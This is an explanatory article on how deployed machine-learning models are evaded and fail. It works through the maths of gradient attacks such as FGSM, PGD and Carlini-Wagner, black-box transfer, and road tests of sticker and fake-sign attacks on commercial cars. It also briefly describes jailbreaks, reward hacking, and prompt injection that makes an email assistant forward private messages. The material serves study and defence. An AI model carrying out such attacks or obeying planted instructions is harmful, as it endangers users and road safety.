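# How deployed machine-learning models are evaded and how they break at run time

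## What counts as evasion or breakage at run time?

Machine learning makes software from examples rather than hand-written rules. To build a program that tells stop signs from speed-limit signs, an engineer collects many labelled photographs and runs a procedure that adjusts the numbers in a mathematical function until its outputs fit the labels. The adjusted function is called a model. Run time, also called inference or deployment, is the period when the model is in use on new inputs. Models fail at run time in two broad ways. In evasion, someone crafts an input that makes the model give the output that person wants, without altering the model. In ordinary breakage, the model fails without an attack, often because the input differs from the examples it learned from.

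### From training to an answer

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each labelled example, the training procedure uses a formula called the loss function to measure how far the model's answer is from the label, then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It often repeats this millions of times. The parameters normally stay fixed after training.

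For each input, a classifier with K categories computes K scores, z₁ to z_K, which can be any size, positive or negative. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to one. Suppose a road-sign classifier gives a photograph scores of 4 for "stop", 2 for "speed limit" and 0 for "give way". The probabilities are then 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. If someone alters the photograph so that the "speed limit" score rises to 4.5 and the other two stay the same, the classifier's answer changes to "speed limit", with 61.8% against 37.5% for "stop", even though its parameters are unchanged.

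Softmax also divides a total probability of 100% among the categories the designer chose, whatever the input is. Shown a photograph of a cow, the road-sign classifier still divides that 100% among its three signs, and one of them may get most of it. A high probability therefore doesn't prove that the input was of a kind the model can handle.

A data distribution is the pattern of which inputs turn up, how often, and with which correct answers. Photographs of road signs in a sunny city follow a different distribution from photographs taken in a northern winter. Training fits a model to one distribution, and good test results justify confidence only for inputs that follow it. Any difference between the training data and the data in use is called distribution shift, which comes in several kinds. An input unlike anything the training data represents is called out-of-distribution.

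### Language models and agents

A language model applies the same arithmetic to text, which it processes as tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes a score for every possible next token. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Developers first train such a model on huge amounts of internet text, then on example answers and human ratings so that it follows instructions and refuses some requests.

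In a finished product, the model's input begins with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), followed by the user's request, and the software may add web pages or documents. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces many security weaknesses to the use of one channel for both instructions and data, which lets anyone who controls some of the data insert instructions.

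An agent is a model connected to tools and run in a loop. Software reads the model's output, carries out the action it specifies, such as searching the web or running code, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. A wrong output can therefore cause the software to delete a file before anyone has read that output.

### On purpose or not, and where

A failure may be deliberate or unintended. Either kind can arise in a single classification, in a generated text, in a situation unlike the training data, in the person who relies on the output, or in an action that nobody supervises. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue from Microsoft and Harvard, collects examples of both kinds. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, draws on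 reports of real incidents. Together with the NIST taxonomy, these works include at least one example of each of the ten combinations of cause and setting.

| Where the failure arises | Someone caused it | Nobody meant it |
|---|---|---|
| One classification | Noise added to an X-ray image changed a model's reading from normal to abnormal, in an experiment that Siva Kumar and colleagues cite. | Faulty face recognition led to wrongful arrests in at least eleven incidents, by Hoffmann's count. |
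| A generated text | Soon after ChatGPT's release, users got it to write instructions for crimes, as Hoffmann reports. | Generative systems threatened users and spread misinformation; Hoffmann classes these cases as AI failures. |
| An unfamiliar situation | An attacker translates a forbidden request into a less common language, which the model can read but its safety training may not have covered, a technique that Vassilev and colleagues list. | A program learned in simulation to avoid lava and failed once testers had moved the lava slightly, in an experiment that Siva Kumar and colleagues cite. |
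| The person relying on the output | Text planted on a web page makes a chatbot recommend a fraudulent product to a trusting user, a danger that Vassilev and colleagues describe. | Software flagged 97% of the recordings of an English test as suspicious, and reviewers still ruled more than half of those invalid, as Hoffmann recounts. |
| An unsupervised action | Planted text makes an email assistant forward private messages to the attacker, another case from Vassilev and colleagues. | An algorithm in Arkansas miscalculated home-care hours for over 19% of a programme's beneficiaries until a lawsuit exposed the errors, as Hoffmann recounts. |

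Researchers staged or foresaw most of the cases in the deliberate column, while most of those in the other column happened to real people. In the English test case, the British government cancelled thousands of visas and began deportations. Hoffmann found in October 2025 that most attacks on AI systems in the incident reports had still taken place in experiments that caused no real-world harm.

The rows also overlap. The reviewers of the English test could go wrong only because a classifier had gone wrong first, and Hoffmann accordingly allows for several mechanisms in one incident. Intent also doesn't necessarily change what happens inside the model. Vassilev and colleagues note that an adversarial example (an input altered on purpose to make a model err) may come from the training distribution or from outside it.

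Intent changes how often a model fails. A classifier that errs on one input in 100,000 and receives 1,000 inputs a day would make a mistake about once every hundred days if no one attacked it. An attacker who can try many variants may find one of the rare bad inputs within hours and then reuse it. Average accuracy measures protection against chance errors, but not against an attacker, who can search for the worst input within reach. There is still a case for worrying about chance first. Siva Kumar and colleagues relay the argument that a stop sign knocked down by the wind is a more realistic hazard than one doctored by an attacker, and that defenders tend to overlook this.

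### What an attacker wants, knows and can change

Calling a model "secure" means little without saying against whom, so researchers state a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change. For the X-ray classifier, the threat model might be an attacker who wants healthy scans to be classified as abnormal, knows nothing about how the model was built, can submit any number of images, and can change each pixel by at most a fixed amount. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε.

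Vassilev and colleagues group attackers' aims by the harm they cause. An attack can make a system unavailable, make its outputs wrong, or extract private information. Evasion belongs to the second group, called integrity violations. For generative systems they add misuse, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the system.

Attacks fall into three categories according to how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and design. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can only send inputs and observe outputs. It matters a lot whether those outputs include the scores or only the winning label. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge and might, for example, know the design but not the parameters. White-box access is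 a strong assumption, which researchers make mainly to test how a system would fare against the worst possible opponent. But it is normal for models whose parameters anyone can download.

Sources define white-box and grey-box attacks differently. In their 2019 catalogue, Siva Kumar and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker knows the learning algorithm or has access to the model's source code. An attacker who knows a model's design but not its parameters would thus be white-box by their definition but grey-box by NIST's. The claim that a defence "withstands white-box attacks" may therefore mean different things depending on the definition used.

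Two other attacks, poisoning and model theft, often appear alongside evasion. Poisoning happens during training, when the attacker plants bad examples in the training data or tampers with the parameters, so the finished model is itself corrupt. Model theft, or model extraction, works through queries at run time, as evasion can, but the attacker wants a copy of the model or details of its construction and does not need it to make mistakes. These categories overlap. An attacker who has reconstructed a model can plan evasion against it with near-white-box knowledge, and a backdoor attack involves both training and run time, since the attacker trains in a hidden trigger and later presents an input that contains it.

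### Three classifications and their disagreements

The NIST taxonomy covers only attacks. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that design flaws also cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy, but they leave these out of scope. They divide systems into predictive ones, such as classifiers, and generative ones. They list evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks for predictive systems, and poisoning, direct prompting attacks (in which the user is the attacker) and indirect prompt injection (in which a third party plants text that the model will read) for generative systems.

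Siva Kumar and colleagues set out to put both kinds in one place. Their catalogue has eleven intentional failures, among them perturbation attacks, poisoning and model stealing, and six unintentional ones:

- reward hacking, where a system exploits a gap between the reward its designers specified and the one they had in mind
- side effects, where it disrupts its surroundings on the way to its goal
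- distributional shifts
- natural adversarial examples, which confuse a model although no attacker has altered them
- common corruptions such as fog, tilt or noise
- testing under unrealistic conditions

They also recorded whether the attacker breaks any technical rule of access in each attack. In seven of the eleven, including perturbation attacks, the attacker breaks none. The attacker sends a query as any customer would, which sets evasion apart from most of what people call hacking.

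Hoffmann classifies harms, which can occur without any failure. The mechanisms are either intentional (harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems) or unintentional (AI failures, failures of human oversight, and integration harm). In integration harm, the system works as its makers intended but causes harm because of the setting in which it is used. For example, a gunfire detector in Chicago sent police on about 70 dispatches a day, and officers then responded more slowly to emergency calls.

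The sharpest disagreement is over the word "intentional". Siva Kumar and colleagues call a failure intentional when an adversary tries to subvert the system. Hoffmann calls a harm intentional when someone, possibly the developer, means to cause it. An app built to make fake nude images of real women is clearly an intentional harm under Hoffmann's scheme, but it isn't a failure under Siva Kumar and colleagues' scheme because the app works. Hoffmann treats intent as a spectrum, with negligence and recklessness in the middle, and counted doubtful cases as unintentional unless there was evidence to the contrary.

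Only Hoffmann has a category for human failures, such as a reviewer who approves a bad output or a driver who stops watching the road. The six unintentional failures that Siva Kumar and colleagues listed in 2019 all lie in the model, its goal or its testing. They define such a failure as a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome", which fits a robot pursuing a badly chosen goal far better than a classifier that misreads a foggy photograph. Their catalogue also predates the wide use of chatbots and has no entry for text that is fluent but false.

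Writers also disagree on terms for attacks on language models. Hoffmann says jailbreaking relies on prompt injection, while Vassilev and colleagues class jailbreaks as one kind of direct prompting attack and treat indirect injection separately. The user's role is a useful way to distinguish jailbreaks from indirect injection. In a jailbreak, the user gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In indirect prompt injection, the user is often the victim, because the attacker's instructions arrive in an email or web page that the model reads on the user's behalf.

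NIST's division into predictive and generative systems is convenient for engineers, who usually know which kind they are running, but the two kinds do not work in deeply different ways. Like a classifier, a language model computes scores and passes them through softmax, and Vassilev and colleagues themselves say that some automated attacks on language models resemble the older attacks on classifiers.

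### Counting incidents

The AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of reports of harm and near misses from AI in use, gives some idea of how incidents divide between the two causes. Of the 988 incidents with a label for intent in a July 2026 copy, 560 (57%) were labelled unintentional, 416 (42%) intentional and 12 (1%) other. In total, 958 of the 988 incidents arose after deployment. Software assigned these labels, so individual ones may be wrong.

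The 416 intentional incidents include much more than attacks on models, because the scheme counts a harm as intentional when it was the expected outcome of pursuing some goal. Fraud using a cloned voice therefore qualifies. In the same copy, 193 incidents fall under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and 84 under disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale. Attacks on AI systems belong under "Privacy & Security", which has 76 incidents and also includes ordinary leaks of personal data. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) similarly attributes most of the 499 publicly reported incidents it analyzes to how people used the systems.

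The balance also depends on which incidents one counts. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, an undated analysis of more incidents from the same database, labels 51% of them intentional, which reverses the majority. In the repository's *incident timeline*, the intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while systems that generate video, voices or images grew to around half of all reported incidents, so much of the rise may reflect deepfakes. Hoffmann sorted a random sample of 200 incidents by her six mechanisms and linked 89 of them to AI failures, more than to any other mechanism.

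None of these figures is a rate, because a collection of incident reports doesn't show how many times people used a system. The incident counts are also unreliable. The database depends on journalism, and Hoffmann warns that it over-represents incidents that attract attention or fit a current debate. One entry may cover a single harm or many related ones, and slow damage, such as harm to education from overreliance, seldom produces an incident that anyone could report.

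## How does a small change to an input flip a classifier's answer?

Anyone who can follow the arithmetic behind a classifier's scores can work out which changes to the input would shift those scores most. A photograph contains so many numbers that the combined effect of changing each one by an amount too small to see can change the classifier's answer.

### The discovery

Spammers were evading learned filters well before 2013, but the published methods for computing an evasion worked only on linear classifiers and a few similarly simple kinds. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) extended such attacks to neural networks and to non-linear support vector machines (SVMs), an older type of classifier. Its main target was a detector of malicious PDF files that counts certain keywords in a file's structure. An attacker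 can easily add keywords to a PDF but can't safely remove them, so the attack only added them. When a linear SVM was set to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless files, adding 5 to 10 keywords got almost every malicious file past it.

In the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the weakness in deep networks that classify images and coined the term "adversarial examples". For every image they tried, they found a nearly identical copy that the network got wrong. They made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label randomly chosen photographs "ostrich" by changing pixel values by an average of 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise did far less damage. On MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, noise that made the digits hardly readable still left about half the answers right, while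 adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large left none right.

The best-known example is a photograph of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The network GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3%. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reproduces the image with these figures. No value had changed by more than 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. Those networks are long obsolete, but Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) still describe deep networks as vulnerable in *Adversarial Frontiers*, where they tested 30 models that developers had trained specifically to resist attack.

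### A linear example

The simplest case is a classifier with one score. It multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is softmax for two categories, turns the score z into a probability. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. Suppose a positive score means "panda", the weights have an average absolute value of 0.01, and the image scores +3, which gives "panda" a probability of 95%.

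An attacker now lowers every value that has a positive weight by 1/255, and raises every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each of these changes reduces the score a little, and together they reduce it by

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

The score falls from +3 to −2.9, and the probability of "panda" falls from 95% to 5%. Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule that changing each of n input values by ε moves the score by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight.

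How far the score moves depends on the direction of each change. If the attacker chose each direction at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the score would typically move by only about 0.015, which is 388 times less (388 is the square root of 150,528, the number of values). Changing more values also moves the score further. An MNIST digit has only 784 values, so changing each by 1/255 in the best direction would move its score by only 0.03 if the weights were the same size.

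A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, but its gradient is a local equivalent. For each input value, the gradient shows how fast the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. Training uses backpropagation to compute gradients with respect to the parameters. An attacker uses the same procedure to compute the gradient with respect to the input, keeping the parameters fixed.

### Attacks that follow the gradient

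The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues applies the linear recipe to a network in one step. The attacker runs the image through the model, computes the loss for the correct label y, takes the gradient with respect to the image x and keeps only the sign of each entry. Every value then moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

To get a particular wrong answer, the attacker computes the loss for that label and changes the input to lower it. With ε at 0.25 on MNIST, a large change that still leaves the digits readable, Goodfellow and colleagues got a neural network to misclassify 89.4% of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

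The budget ε in FGSM limits the largest change to any single value (L∞). Other attacks limit the straight-line distance between the original and altered images (L2), the sum of the sizes of the changes (L1) or the number of values changed (L0). None of these measures corresponds exactly to what a person would notice.

One step works well only if the gradient at the starting image is a good guide to the whole distance. Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes it along the way. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it as follows:

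1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient there and move every value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project the result back into the permitted region. Under an L∞ budget, this means resetting any value that has strayed more than ε from the original to the nearest permitted value.
4. Return to step 2 and repeat a set number of times. Then, if there is computing time left, start again from another random point.

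In symbols, with Π for the projection, each round computes

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

With a budget of 8 and a step of 2, five upward steps would move a pixel from 100 to 110 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, but the projection limits it to 108.

PGD's extra steps make it a stronger attack than FGSM. Mądry and colleagues tested both on a network they had trained on adversarial examples made from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. The network classified 87.3% of the unaltered photographs correctly, 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. The researchers also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended in different places but with very similar losses, so the researchers conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find inputs with much higher losses than PGD.

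FGSM and PGD fix the budget and look for the largest error within it. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that produces an error at all. Szegedy and colleagues' original attack was of this kind, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, improved on it. For a wrong label t that the attacker has chosen, their attack looks for a change δ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

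‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( largest score of any other label − score of t, 0 )

The first term is the size of the change (squared in the L2 version), and the second is a penalty that stays above zero until t scores as high as every other label. If the road-sign classifier scores "stop" at 4 and "speed limit" at 2, and the attacker wants "speed limit", the penalty f starts at 4 − 2 = 2 and reaches zero when the two scores are equal. The constant c balances the two terms. If c is too small, the attack seldom succeeds, and if it is too large, the change is bigger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the best c in 20 rounds, each with up to 10,000 gradient steps.

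Carlini and Wagner found that the choice of the attack's objective, f, matters a great deal. Softmax is almost flat when a model is confident, so an objective based on its probabilities gives the attacker hardly any gradient to follow at first. For one such objective, the average gradient was about a millionth near the original image and one half at the nearest adversarial example. An objective based on the scores that go into softmax doesn't have this problem. In an extreme case, they fooled a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, by changing only the last binary digit of each pixel value.

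DeepFool, an attack that Carlini and Wagner describe, uses less computation. It treats the network as linear, calculates the smallest change that would move the input into another category, and takes a step in that direction. It repeats this process from the modified input until the classifier's answer changes.

### Attacking without the weights

All these methods need the model's parameters. An attacker without them can either estimate the gradient by trial and error or compute the attack on a different model and hope it also works on the target.

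If the system returns scores, the attacker can raise one input value slightly and see how the scores change. Estimating a single gradient this way would take at least 150,528 queries, one for each input value, so practical attacks change many values at once, often at random, and keep the changes that help. If the system returns only a label, the attacker can start from an image that already has the wrong label and move it towards the original image in small steps, undoing any step that restores the right label. This needs no gradient, but it takes many queries, which the owner may notice or charge for.

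The second option relies on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. Biggio and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew the PDF detector's classifier type and which keywords it counted, but had neither its parameters nor its training data. This attacker collected 100 files, a fifth as many as the detector had learned from, submitted them to the detector and trained a substitute model on its answers. Evasions computed on the substitute worked against the real detector almost as often as those computed with full knowledge. *Wild Patterns* (2017) explains that a substitute also lets an attacker compute evasions for models that have no usable gradient, such as decision trees.

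Szegedy and colleagues tested whether changes that fool one neural network also fool another trained on different data. They split the MNIST training set in half and trained networks of the same design on each half. The smallest changes that fooled the first network caused errors on 5.9% of digits in the second, but changes about 60% larger raised this to 43%. Random noise of the larger size caused errors on 2.7%. An attacker who can't see the target network can therefore fool it more often by making somewhat larger changes.

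Transfer also depends on how alike the two models are. Mądry and colleagues' hardened CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 87.3% on unaltered photographs. Attacking it directly with seven steps of PGD reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. Examples computed on a separately trained copy reduced it to 64.2%, and examples computed on a copy with ordinary training reduced it only to 86.0%. A model with unusual training is therefore harder to attack without direct access, at least until someone builds a better substitute.

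### Why such inputs exist

Szegedy and colleagues at first suggested that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets scattered among ordinary inputs, like rational numbers among the reals. These pockets would be too improbable to appear in a test set, but every image would have one nearby. Goodfellow and colleagues found evidence against this. When they changed an image of a digit steadily along the FGSM direction, the wrong answers filled a continuous stretch. The theory also doesn't explain why two networks would share the same pockets, and *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) treats it as an early idea that later findings undermined.

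Goodfellow and colleagues proposed instead that networks are too linear. Designers choose components that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train, but this also lets small changes add up, as in the worked example. If this is right, plain linear models should be just as vulnerable, a single step should often be enough, and attacks should transfer between models because models trained for the same task learn similar weights. There is good evidence for all of this. On a linear model that tells 3s from 7s, FGSM raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. When a deep network and a simple softmax classifier both got an adversarial digit wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. Carlini and Wagner also found that the wrong label's score rises almost linearly as an image is gradually changed into its adversarial copy, with a correlation above 0.9.

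Many networks are made of linear pieces. They follow one linear formula within each small region of possible inputs and switch to another at the border. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial copy lie in different regions, contrary to the linear account, and that the network is less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. Mądry and colleagues found successful changes that pointed partly against the gradient. These results can be consistent with Carlini and Wagner's, since a line made of many short segments may still be nearly straight overall. But linearity then looks more like a useful approximation than a cause. Also, under the rule εmn, larger images are more vulnerable only if the average weight doesn't shrink in proportion as the number of values grows.

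*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues instead that the cause lies in the data, because images contain patterns that really predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. For a problem with two labels, −1 and +1, a feature is a function f that assigns a number to each image x. It is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average, meaning that it tends to agree with the label y. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. A useful feature that isn't robust is called "non-robust". Ordinary training rewards anything that predicts the label, so networks learn non-robust features along with the ones that people use.

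The main evidence is a relabelling experiment. Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as some other category, then relabelled it with that category. To a person the new labels look wrong, with a dog labelled "cat" and a ship labelled "frog". They trained a new network only on these images, and it did well on normal photographs with their true labels. The dogs labelled "cat" must therefore have contained something that helps to recognise real cats, and only the alteration could have supplied it. In a companion experiment, they removed the non-robust features from the training images. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts that networks trained on the result were less vulnerable, but also less accurate on ordinary images.

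This account explains transfer, because any model trained on similar data would learn the same fragile patterns. Critics dispute what those patterns are. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* asks whether they are properties of the world or artefacts. It also reports experiments in which people guessed the machine's label for some adversarial images more often than chance would predict, which casts some doubt on the claim that people cannot understand such features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) compares the patterns across several ways of training networks and rejects the view that they are real features. The relabelling experiment also shows only that some adversarial changes carry useful information, not that all of them do.

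The third account is geometric and doesn't depend on any facts about networks. Suppose each of an image's n values came independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a classifier erred on 1% of such images. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about bell curves, then implies that at least half of all images lie within a distance of 2.33 of an error, however the errors are arranged. This distance doesn't depend on n, while the typical length of an image, measured from the origin, is √n, or 388 for 150,528 values. A change of 0.6% of that length would therefore be enough to reach an error for at least half of the images. Cutting the error rate to 0.01% would increase the distance only to 3.72.

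Real images lie close to a thin surface within the space of possible inputs, called the data manifold, since almost any random combination of pixel values looks like static. If they filled the space instead, as the argument above assumes, every imperfect classifier would be vulnerable and the only remedy would be to make fewer errors. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) found that standard attacks push images off this surface, and that a network's vulnerability to them was mostly unrelated to its ordinary error rate. The two were correlated only for attacks that stayed on the surface. Human vision is also evidence against a strong version of the argument, because people receive very detailed images too and a change of 1/255 doesn't make them see a gibbon.

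The accounts suggest different fixes. The linear account attributes the problem to the type of model, the feature account to what training rewards, and the geometric account to the number of dimensions together with any remaining errors. Mądry and colleagues' results favour the feature account. An ordinarily trained MNIST network classified only 6.4% of digits correctly under FGSM, while a network with the same architecture and number of input pixels, trained on attacked digits, classified 89.3% correctly under their strongest attack. But the gain on CIFAR-10 was much smaller, so changing the training hardly solves the problem.

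### Combining attacks to measure robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each one within a stated budget. Nobody can try every permitted change, so researchers run attacks and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. This estimate is usually too high, because an attack may fail where a successful change exists. For example, in Biggio and colleagues' first experiments, neural networks seemed much harder to evade than SVMs because the networks' scores were so flat in places that the search for an evasion never started. The attack worked far better after Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew each malicious file towards known harmless ones.

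Different attacks fail on different images, so it helps to use several. AutoAttack, the standard tool, runs four attacks in a fixed order and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one is a minimum-norm attack. The last, Square Attack, uses only the model's scores, so it still works when gradients are uninformative. AutoAttack has no settings to tune, so different laboratories can compare their results, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to rank models.

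Scionis and colleagues object that AutoAttack tests only one perturbation budget (ε) at a time. A model that does better than another at a small ε may do worse at a larger one. When they changed the L2 budget from the leaderboard's usual value, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. AutoAttack also can't show how much better a stronger attack would have done, and the amount of computation it uses is fixed.

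Their alternative uses minimum-norm attacks and records, for each image, the smallest successful change that any of them has found. These distances give the robust accuracy for every budget. If the distances for four images are 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.5, robust accuracy is 50% at a budget of 0.5 and 25% at a budget of 1. An algorithm chooses the attacks by starting with none and repeatedly giving more computing time to whichever attack improves the estimate most for the time it uses. Scionis and colleagues chose their combinations on 17 hardened models and tested them on 13 others. They scored each method by how close it came, across all budgets, to the best result of their whole pool of attacks. With 12,000 passes through the model, their combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models under L1, on 12 under L2 and on 10 under L∞.

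The margins were mostly small. Under L∞, both methods scored above 98% on all 13 models, and the largest gap was 98.4% against 93.7%, for one ImageNet model under L2. The comparison also somewhat favours the newer method, because AutoAttack produces no distances, so Scionis and colleagues had to run it at ten budgets and draw straight lines between the results. A score of 100% means only that a method matched the best in their pool of attacks, which includes a new variant of PGD that they designed for the purpose. A stronger attack from outside the pool would lower every model's measured robustness, and failed attacks can't prove that no smaller successful change exists.

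## Do evasion attacks work on products in use?

Evasion attacks work on some products, but a high success rate on a research model doesn't reliably predict which ones. The attacks in the previous section change numbers in a file that goes straight into a model. Someone attacking a car's sign recognition has to print a pattern and put it beside a road, and the pattern must still work when a moving car's camera photographs it.

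### From a file to a street

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *The Outline of Deception* that physical attacks need much larger changes than digital ones, which makes them easier for people to notice. The changes must be larger because printers can't reproduce every colour, cameras lose fine detail, and a sticker looks different from 5 metres and from 30, or in sun and in shade. Any of these effects would wipe out a change of 1/255 per pixel.

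Attackers prepare for changing conditions with a method known as expectation over transformation. At each step, the software makes many simulated views of the pattern by resizing it, rotating it, changing the brightness and pasting it onto different backgrounds. It runs all the views through a model, averages the losses and adjusts the pattern along the gradient of that average. In symbols, it looks for the pattern δ that minimises

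average over random views v of L(v(δ), t)

where t is the answer the attacker wants. Suppose one pattern has a loss of 0.1 from the front and 6 from the side, while another has a loss of 1 from both. The second has the lower average, so the method prefers it, although the first is better from the front. Some attacks add a penalty for colours that printers reproduce badly.

The attacker also can't inspect the product's model, because manufacturers keep it secret, and a car's display shows only whether a sign was detected, without the model's scores. Researchers therefore usually compute the pattern on a public model and rely on it transferring to the product's model. A product may also combine many camera frames or check the camera against a map or another sensor, so fooling the model on one image may not change what the product does.

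### Hiding signs from four cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of such attacks on commercial cars; earlier studies had tested one car model at most. They took four recent cars from leading brands in the United States and tried three published hiding attacks, which use stickers to stop a system from detecting a sign. They computed each attack on two public models. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs (one did both), which made 30 combinations of attack, public model, car and sign.

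The researchers drove past each doctored sign three times, at 5 miles an hour on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to other models. The original figures also didn't predict which attack would do best. An attack with a reported transfer rate of 89.8% failed on every car, while one with a rate of 18.9% was one of the two that succeeded.

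Three runs are too few to show that an attack always works. An attack with a true success rate of 80% would succeed three times in a row about half the time. The runs were also done at slow speed in steady light, so they don't show what would happen in traffic.

Wang and colleagues suspect that one major reason for the failures is a feature they call spatial memorisation. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, removed the sign, waited up to a minute and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present until they had passed its location. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for only about three seconds.

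This kind of memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose a car approaches through m stretches of road, each long enough for it to detect and store a sign, and an attack works in each stretch with probability x. To hide a real sign, the attack must work in every stretch. To create a false sign, it has to work in only one. The chances of success are

hiding: xᵐ  faking: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

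If x is 50% and there are five stretches, hiding succeeds 3.1% of the time and faking succeeds 96.9% of the time. Earlier papers mostly averaged success over all distances, so they would have reported 50% for both. Wang and colleagues applied a fuller version of the formula to the three hiding attacks, in tests where the attacker knew the model completely. The success rates fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, from 87.1% to 45.1%, and from 47.5% to 5.2%.

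The formula treats the stretches as independent, but a sticker that works at 20 metres may well be more likely to work at 15, which would make hiding easier than the formula predicts. Memory also can't explain all the failed attacks, because the one car that showed no such memory still resisted all six versions of the attacks, and the car that two attacks fooled did have it.

The results also don't show how much protection several sensors would give. The test signs were temporary, so no map could have contained them, and the researchers found no evidence that the brands they tested combine the camera with other sources to recognise signs.

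### Making a false sign appear

A year later, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported 97% success in making two commercial cars detect a sign that wasn't there. Two of the researchers had also worked on the four-car study, which had a different goal.

The researchers used an image generator to produce pictures that resemble graffiti or logos. Their software adjusted each picture until a public model detected the chosen sign in it, while steering the generator away from features people use to recognize the sign, such as the word "STOP". In a survey of 121 people, 21% said the resulting images contained a real sign, compared with 90% for images of genuine signs.

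For the road test, the researchers placed printed pictures of false signs in front of the cars or off to the side. The signs were a 5 km/h speed limit and a warning of children crossing. The researchers drove past ten times in each scenario while a passenger watched the displays. After each run, they moved the car away from the site and made sure that its memory was clear, because a car that had detected the sign once might have displayed it again on later runs, and one success could have counted several times. Within each run, the car's memory still helped the attacker, because a single detection was enough.

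The 97% is compatible with the 6.67% for hiding attacks because the attack that reached 97% had an easier aim and a better method. In a simulation with eight detection models, its pictures fooled the models 82.7% of the time on average, compared with 17.0% for an older method of faking signs. Neither study tested both aims on the same cars, so the results don't show how much the aim and the method each contributed to the difference.

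Ma and colleagues acknowledge that two cars and two kinds of sign may not represent other products. On a research model, their fake stop sign worked in 85.4% of video frames on a sunny day but only 47.8% at night, although a short run of successful frames might still be enough to fool a car that remembers the signs it detects. Both studies judged success by what appeared on the car's display, and neither showed a real car braking or missing a stop because of an attack. In a driving simulator, the fake stop sign made the car stop in all ten trials.

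### Malware, where nobody looks at the input

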